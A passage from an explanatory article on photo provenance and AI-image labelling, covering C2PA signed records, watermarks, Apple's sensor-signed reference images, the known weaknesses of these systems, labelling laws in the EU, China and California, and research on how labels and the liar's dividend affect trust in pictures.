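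These audits concern labels on AI pictures, so they are only indirect evidence about signed photographs. A missing label could mean that the platform deleted the record, never read it, or read it and chose not to show it. In all three cases, a photographer's readers would not see the proof that a picture is genuine.

C2PA has a partial remedy for pictures that have lost their record. A company can store a copy of the record online and find it through a watermark hidden in the picture, or by comparing the picture's general appearance with stored descriptions. Both methods can survive compression, which breaks an exact hash, but they are less certain than an exact match.

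### When the record and the watermark disagree

A signed record and a watermark can point to opposite conclusions even when both work as designed. Suppose someone generates a picture of a flood with a tool that adds a signed record and a SynthID watermark, then takes a screenshot. The screenshot keeps the watermark but loses the record. They crop and save the screenshot in an editing program that supports Content Credentials. The program signs an accurate record that lists the crop but doesn't mention AI, because it had no information about where the screenshot came from.

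Every hash in the new record matches, and the certificate is valid. A website that reads only signed records would show a history of light editing, while a watermark checker would find an AI watermark. The watermark is the better guide here because the record begins with an unsigned file and so is no evidence of the picture's origin. Readers would have to look closely at the history to notice that.

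A conflict between an AI watermark and a camera's signature is harder to resolve. The camera may have a flaw like Nikon's, or the photographer may have pointed it at a generated picture. A forger may have transferred a watermark onto a genuine photograph, as Wang and colleagues did in their tests. The photographer may also have used an AI tool to tidy up the picture, in which case both signals are correct.

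That last case is likely to become common. Apple said it would add SynthID later in 2026 to most pictures that people edit with its AI tools, so an owner who brightens a photograph may have both a watermarked copy and a genuine reference image of the same scene. Comparing the two images is more useful than either signal alone because it shows what the tool changed. Such a comparison could also have helped the politicians Full Fact investigated support their denials.

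### Genuine signatures on misleading pictures

Signed records mostly show whether a camera made a picture and whether anyone changed it. They do much less to show whether the claim attached to it is true. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) notes that a reference image can't show whether somebody staged the scene or presented the image misleadingly. For example, Hippolyte Bayard's staged portrait of himself as a drowned man would have passed every check if he had been able to sign it.

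| What the forger does | Would a signed camera record expose it? |
| --- | --- |
| Removes a person from a real photograph | Yes, if viewers can compare it with the signed original |
| Generates the whole picture | Not directly, since it merely lacks a camera record, like most genuine pictures |
| Photographs a generated picture on a screen | Only if the system checks for depth or for screens |
| Presents an old photograph as today's | Yes, if the record survives and somebody reads the date |
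| Names the wrong town | Only if the record includes a location |
| Stages the scene | No |

The fourth row is encouraging, because miscaptioning was the most common trick in both large studies of false pictures online. A ten-year-old photograph of a flood could not carry a record dated this morning. The fifth row is less encouraging. Apple's system doesn't use location data, partly because it is often inaccurate and can endanger the photographer, so somebody who photographs a flood today can still caption it with the name of another town.

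Photographing a screen is probably the easiest attack on a signing camera. The forger needs a good monitor, a steady hand and a few minutes, while getting the signing key out of the camera's chip takes rare skill. The camera's signature is valid because the sensor did record the light from the monitor. Worse, the signed record gives the time of the second photograph, so an old picture of a flood, photographed from a screen today, would carry today's date.

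Developers raised this objection to Apple's system soon after the design paper appeared, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Gregory notes that specialist camera apps have checked for pictures of screens for some time, but that Apple's paper doesn't specify whether its secret fraud check does. Sony's depth data should catch a flat monitor, but it would help less against three-dimensional models such as Edward Amet's battleships.

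### Photographers who need to stay anonymous

Gregory works for WITNESS, a human rights group that began building tools for trustworthy recordings about fifteen years ago, when people were dismissing genuine footage from places such as Syria as fake. He and his colleagues wanted a "proof mode" on every camera, but they also worried about what it might reveal. If viewers believe a picture only when they know who took it, a person who films soldiers shooting at a crowd has to risk their safety to be believed.

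Gregory helped to write C2PA's analysis of the harms its standard could cause, and the standard does take this one into account. C2PA intends the records to be voluntary, lets people redact information from them, and has moved personal identity out of its core specification, as the World Privacy Forum describes in a report. A camera or a program makes the basic signature, which doesn't have to name anyone. Under CAWG's *Identity Assertion*, a companion specification, a named person or organisation can add a separate signature.

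A signature can identify a photographer even if it doesn't name them. If a camera uses the same certificate for every picture, anyone can tell that two pictures came from the same camera. If a photographer posted holiday pictures under her own name and a picture of a massacre anonymously, the certificate would connect the massacre picture to her name. The camera's maker can prevent this by using a new key for each picture, as Google does on the Pixel 10. Nikon's service, by contrast, requires photographers to register for an account. A photographer's anonymity therefore depends more on how each company applies the standard than on the standard itself.

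Apple argues that nobody should have to give up anonymity to prove that a photograph is authentic. All its reference images carry the same Apple signature, and an outsider should not be able to tell whether two of them came from the same phone. Schneier (2026) writes in *Apple's Verified Photography System* that the system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone, but Apple's paper lists preventing this as a core requirement.

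The anonymity has limits, because Apple's servers need the sensor's unique identifiers to authenticate a picture. According to MacRumors, which read the privacy notice in a test version of the software, Apple receives sensor data, a hash and the result of the check, but not the raw photograph. Photographers can also reveal their identity when they share a picture. 9to5Mac's *Apple is working on a way to authenticate that a photo came* reports that, according to the same notice, some ways of sharing can send the recipient the picture's hardware identifiers and the parts that were cropped out. A photographer who cropped out a witness's face would need to know which sharing options to avoid.

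### People without a signing camera

Most people don't own a camera that signs its pictures, and many who do won't have turned the feature on when something happens in front of them. C2PA says that its records are optional and that a missing record is no sign of forgery. The second point is right while few genuine pictures have records, but it becomes less true as signing spreads.

Take the insurer again, with 1% of its pictures fake, and suppose that forgers manage to get a valid camera signature on one fake in 1,000. If 5% of honest customers send signed photographs, the likelihood ratio for an unsigned picture being real is

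95% ÷ 99.9% ≈ 0.95

The chance that an unsigned picture is fake hardly moves from 1%. If 90% of honest customers send signed photographs, the ratio becomes

10% ÷ 99.9% ≈ 0.1

and the chance that an unsigned picture is fake rises to about 9%. The honest customer with an old phone has done nothing differently, yet the insurer now has a reason to doubt her. She is also likely to be poorer than the customers with new phones. At that point a claims handler may start to insist on signatures, and the scheme is voluntary only for people who don't need to make a claim.

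Rini's bystander with a smartphone video of police violence faces the same problem with higher stakes. A signature could restore some of the independence that Rini thinks easily made fakes took away. But Apple's system covered photographs when it launched, and the bystander is recording video. The bystander would also have to own the right phone and choose the right mode before the violence ended.

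Apps can help some of these people. WITNESS and its partners at the Guardian Project developed what is now ProofMode, which records evidence about a picture at capture without a special sensor. An app relies on the phone's operating system to pass on what the sensor recorded, so a forger who compromises the phone could give the app false data. Apple moved its signature into the sensor to prevent this attack. Compromising a phone is still much more work than typing a sentence into an image generator.

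## Labels, marking laws and public trust in pictures

Photographers can choose whether to sign their pictures, and until recently most AI companies had the same choice about marking theirs. China made marking compulsory in September 2025, and the European Union and California followed in August 2026. These laws help people find out that a picture came from AI, but viewers still have to judge what a label, or the lack of one, implies about the claim attached to the picture.

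### What the European Union requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It places one duty on companies that supply image generators and another on people and organisations that use them professionally.

Suppliers must add a machine-readable mark to pictures their systems generate or substantially change, using watermarks, signed records or other methods. They must also give the public a way to detect the mark. Suppliers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply.

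Professional users must tell viewers when a picture is a "deep fake". The Act defines this as AI-generated or manipulated material that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. A hidden watermark isn't enough, because viewers must be able to notice the label without special tools.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the definition broadly. A picture can meet it even if the user doesn't intend to deceive anyone. An invented person counts if they could plausibly exist, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't. An advertiser can usually put a real car in front of generated scenery without a label, but must label a generated picture that makes the car look better than it is.

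There are several exemptions:

- Private individuals don't have to label deep fakes they make for purely personal reasons, even if they post them on social media. Someone who regularly earns money from the activity counts as a professional.
- Platforms that only host other people's pictures have no duty under Article 50, though the Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels.
- Suppliers don't have to mark the results of standard editing. Small changes, such as correcting colours or removing a passer-by, may also be too minor to create a deep fake. The guidelines are stricter about news photographs.
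- Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a discreet disclosure that doesn't spoil them.
- Nobody has to go back and label deep fakes made before 2 August 2026.

A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

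Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, to show that they comply with the law. By 18 November 2026 the European Commission's list of signatories had 266 names, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). xAI, whose Grok chatbot produced the sexualised pictures on X, isn't on the list. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the law and show in some other way that they do.

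### What China and California require

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies, require a visible label on generated material and a hidden one in the file's data that identifies the service that made it. The rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover both the services that generate material and those that distribute it, as Wu and colleagues note. People who post generated material must declare it.

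Chinese platforms must check pictures for the hidden label and tell viewers the result. They describe a picture as generated if it has the label, as "possibly" generated if it has no label but the user has declared it AI-generated, and as "suspected" of being generated if they detect only other traces of AI. The provider of an AI generator can supply a picture without a visible label at a user's request, but it must explain the user's duty to label the picture and must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

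California has concentrated on hidden marks. The California Business and Professions Code's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) originally covered generators with more than a million monthly users. They had to hide a record in each picture, provide a free checking tool and offer users the option of a visible label. Amendments in 2025 moved the start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for other companies:

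- From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for standard provenance records (records of a file's origin and editing history) and let users inspect them. They must not knowingly strip these records out.
- From the same date, websites that offer AI models for download must not knowingly offer a generator that fails to add the required marks.
- From 1 January 2028, new models of cameras and phones must add a hidden record to photographs by default, as far as this is technically feasible. It gives the maker, the device and the time, but not the place.

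The state rewrote the rules for generators eight weeks after they took effect. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the new version applies to generators of any size that the public in California can use. Generators no longer have to offer a visible label. They must still add hidden marks, except for minor changes such as cropping or adjusting colours. Systems designed mainly as assistive technology are exempt until 2029.

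| | European Union | China | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image generators | Hidden mark and a way to detect it | Visible and hidden labels | Hidden mark and a free checking tool |
| People who post pictures | Visible label on deep fakes, for professional users only | Must declare AI material | No duty under this act |
| Platforms | No duty under Article 50 | Must check for labels and inform viewers | Must show and keep records from 2027 |
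| Camera makers | No duty | No duty | Must add records by default from 2028 |

The penalties also differ greatly. California's 2025 text sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. A violation that lasts a year would therefore cost about $1.8 million, which a large company could easily pay.

### Forgeries the laws don't reach

The record doesn't support the claim that earlier fakes "were relatively easy to detect", which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) used partly to justify the platform and camera rules. It took 112 years for anyone to publish a full account of how Gardner and O'Sullivan rearranged the dead at Gettysburg. Most misleading pictures also involve no AI. In the Community Notes data from X, 60% of the misleading images were miscaptioned, so a law about AI marks would not apply to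 them. The EU and Chinese rules also don't cover photographs pasted together by hand.

Downloadable models are another gap. The EU's rules cover open-source generators but exempt free, open-source components, such as models, that aren't complete AI systems on their own. California's rule for download sites should make unmarked generators harder to find, but it can't affect copies people already have or stop people from switching the marking off.

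California has also banned the deletion of digital watermarks, under a law announced in *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 30 September 2026). The penalty can deter forgers only if somebody can identify who removed the watermark.

These gaps affect what viewers can infer from a label. In an invented example, 1,000 pictures include 900 unforged photographs, 80 generated pictures made without intent to deceive, and 20 generated forgeries. Honest people mostly comply, so 90% of their generated pictures carry a label, compared with 10% of the forgeries. Labels therefore appear on 72 of the 80 honestly made pictures and 2 of the 20 forgeries.

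Of the 74 labelled pictures, 2 (2.7%) are forgeries, compared with 18 (1.9%) of the 926 unlabelled pictures. A viewer who distrusted every labelled picture would reject 72 pictures that are not forgeries along with the 2 that are, and would miss the other 18 forgeries. The label identifies AI pictures, as the law requires, but it is nearly useless for identifying forgeries.

### Marks that name the photographer

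Rules meant for AI can also reveal the identities of people who never use it. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) describes a scenario from a WITNESS report. A documentary film-maker enters her name when she installs editing software, and the software adds it by default to the signed record of every file. Months later she films managers confronting workers and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but the file still contains her name.

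WITNESS supports transparency rules in general, but warns that governments could extend them. A state could require journalists to register their identity before their pictures can carry a trusted signature, without changing the technical standard. Even if the pictures carry no name, the times, places and device details recorded across many of them could reveal a photographer's movements.

California's law only partly addresses this. It requires platforms to show data about a device or program, but not data that could identify a user. However, the 2025 amendment excludes anything inside a digital signature from its definition of personal data, and bars platforms from knowingly stripping signatures. A platform might therefore have to keep the film-maker's name if it were inside her signature.

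### A truthful label on a false emergency

The fabricated Chongqing bridge video carried the kind of label that China's rules require. Its publisher still received six days of administrative detention, according to Chinese state media reports that Wu and colleagues cite.

A viewer in Chongqing could have believed the label and still taken the video for a reconstruction of a real collapse, because broadcasters often use computer graphics to show accidents that nobody filmed. To prevent that mistake, a label would have to deny the event, for example "No bridge has collapsed". Software that reads watermarks can't supply that label, because someone first has to check whether a bridge collapsed.

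The case also shows why penalties for false claims matter separately from marking rules. An old photograph of a different collapsed bridge would have caused the same alarm without needing an AI label. However, a power to punish false alarms can also threaten people who report real emergencies that officials want to hide.

### What labels do to belief

Labeling a claim as false works fairly well. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) showed 212 Americans 20 false headlines with AI-generated pictures and 20 true headlines with real ones. People rated their belief in each headline from 0 to 10. Average belief in the false headlines dropped from 4.14 to 2.13 after a message stated that each one was false.

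Before the corrections, people believed false headlines more when the picture looked real to them. Each extra point of realism on the 10-point scale went with 0.36 points more belief. This doesn't prove that realism caused the belief, because the same people rated both and the pictures showed different scenes. But the corrections worked about equally well whether or not the picture looked realistic, which is encouraging if image generators keep improving.

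A label about origin gives viewers less information. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested such labels on news headlines rather than pictures. Their two experiments had 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. An AI label lowered belief in both true and false headlines, even when a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false. Many participants assumed "AI-generated" meant no human had been involved.

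The same may happen with photographs. Someone who uses AI to brighten a genuine picture may end up with a label that makes viewers doubt the whole scene. The experiment can't show how often this would happen, because headlines don't provide the direct evidence that people expect from a photograph.

Even viewers who believe a label may be unable to ignore what they have seen. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people fake videos of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. A warning that the video was fake reduced its influence but did not remove it. Some people who believed the warning still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt.

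Labels can also affect the pictures that don't have one. Gordon Pennycook and three colleagues tested this with fact-checkers' warnings on headlines, in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). Among 5,271 participants, those who saw warnings on some false headlines were slightly more likely than those who saw no warnings to believe the false headlines that had none. They seem to have assumed that somebody had checked the rest. In a second experiment, marking some true headlines as verified removed the effect.

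The second result doesn't directly support labelling camera photographs as well as generated ones, which California's platforms will have to do from 2027. In the experiment, "verified" meant that the headline was true, whereas a camera record shows only that a device took the picture. If viewers confuse the two, a camera label could lead them to trust a staged or miscaptioned photograph.

### Denying a genuine picture

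The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes* (2019). They argued that teaching the public how convincing fakes can be also helps liars, because it makes their false denials more plausible.

In the earlier invented example, cheap forgery raised a viewer's doubt about a claim supported by a photograph from 2% to 17%. A politician caught in a genuine photograph benefits from this extra doubt without forging anything.

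In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians really benefit. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults either read about or watched videos of real scandals involving politicians' remarks, then saw an invented response from the politician.

After written reports, two kinds of denial raised support for the politician, including among people from other parties. In one, the politician suggested that nobody could know what was true any more. In the other, the politician blamed opponents for spreading lies, which encouraged supporters to rally round. Both helped the politician more than an apology or silence did. The denials made little or no difference when people had watched the video. Neither kind reduced people's general trust in the media.

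The experiments didn't include still photographs. If Rini is right that people already relied on video to back up photographs, a denial might work better against a photograph than against a video, but that is a guess. The experiments also predate today's video generators, so video may now protect less well against denials than it did then.

In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was an AI fake, citing the lack of a reflection of the crowd in the side of her plane. His claim was easy to disprove because thousands of people had been there, and news agencies and members of the public had photographs and videos from many other angles. It would have been far harder to disprove with only one witness and one photograph.

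In September 2025 Trump also dismissed a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window as probably AI-generated, although his press office had already indicated to reporters that it was real. He then said that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI, which is the tactic Chesney and Citron described.

### The White House's altered arrest photograph

Politicians can also use altered pictures while their supporters treat authenticity as unimportant. The White House, for example, shared an altered picture that showed Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest after a protest at a church in St Paul, Minnesota. The White House spokesman Kaelan Dorr replied that "the memes will continue" when reporters asked about the change.

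He treated the picture as a joke, but the account that posted it also publishes official announcements, and the arrest was real. Someone who saw only the tearful version would have been misled about how Levy Armstrong behaved. As with Stalin's retouched photographs, people could prove the alteration because an earlier copy survived, which in this case the government itself had published.

A European ministry that used AI to make the same change today would probably have to label the picture visibly. The EU's lighter rule for satire applies only when the satire is evident, and if a picture both informs and amuses, the European Commission gives priority to its informative side. Article 50 would not apply if an employee painted the tears on by hand, even though the picture would mislead viewers in the same way.

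Harris advised relying on careful sources, and many people would count a government among them, at least for the basic facts of an arrest. Once a government has altered one photograph and defended it as a meme, people have more reason to question its genuine photographs. Its opponents also gain a believable excuse to dismiss any genuine picture it publishes that embarrasses them.

### Whether trust has fallen

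The best-known surveys that repeat the same questions every year are about news, not photographs. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report*, which covers dozens of countries, 40% of people said in 2023 that they trusted most news most of the time, and the share was the same in 2024 and 2025. The share worried about telling what is real from what is fake online was 56% in 2023, 59% in 2024 and 58% in 2025.

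So trust in news did not collapse in the years when generated pictures became common, and concern rose only slightly. This is weak evidence about trust in photographs, because a person could stop believing pictures from strangers and still trust a newspaper as much as before, or more. The averages could also hide large changes in particular countries. A better survey would show people a fresh sample of ordinary photographs every year and ask how sure they were that each was genuine.

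Even if such a survey found more doubt, that would not necessarily be bad news. Doubt is useful if people direct it at the right pictures. Suppose a viewer looks at 1,000 pictures, 20 of them forged, and believes 80% of the genuine ones and 40% of the forgeries. After a warning about AI she becomes more suspicious of everything, and believes 60% of the genuine pictures and 30% of the forgeries. She now rejects two more forgeries, but also another 196 genuine pictures. (These figures are invented too.)

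Efforts to warn people about deepfakes and misinformation seem to make them doubt genuine material too. In two survey experiments for *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that people who read a warning became more likely to disbelieve genuine political videos, and no better at recognising altered ones. Emma Hoes and colleagues found a milder problem in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), a study of 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false claims, but also reduced belief in true ones.

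Looking closely at a picture may be more selective than a general warning, reducing belief in false headlines with little effect on belief in true ones. The 212 people in the experiment by Guo and colleagues rated how realistic and surprising each picture was, and how well it supported its headline, before saying how much they believed the headline. Another 150 skipped these ratings. Belief in false headlines was 4.14 among those who rated the pictures and 4.41 among those who didn't, while belief in true headlines was almost identical, at 4.81 and 4.78.

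The difference is about a quarter of a point on a 10-point scale, between two groups recruited separately, so the result needs to be replicated. The false headlines all came with pictures from Midjourney, and the true ones with news photographs, so people may have noticed flaws that newer generators no longer leave. Rating how well a picture supports its headline could remain useful for longer, because it makes people consider what the picture would prove even if it were genuine.
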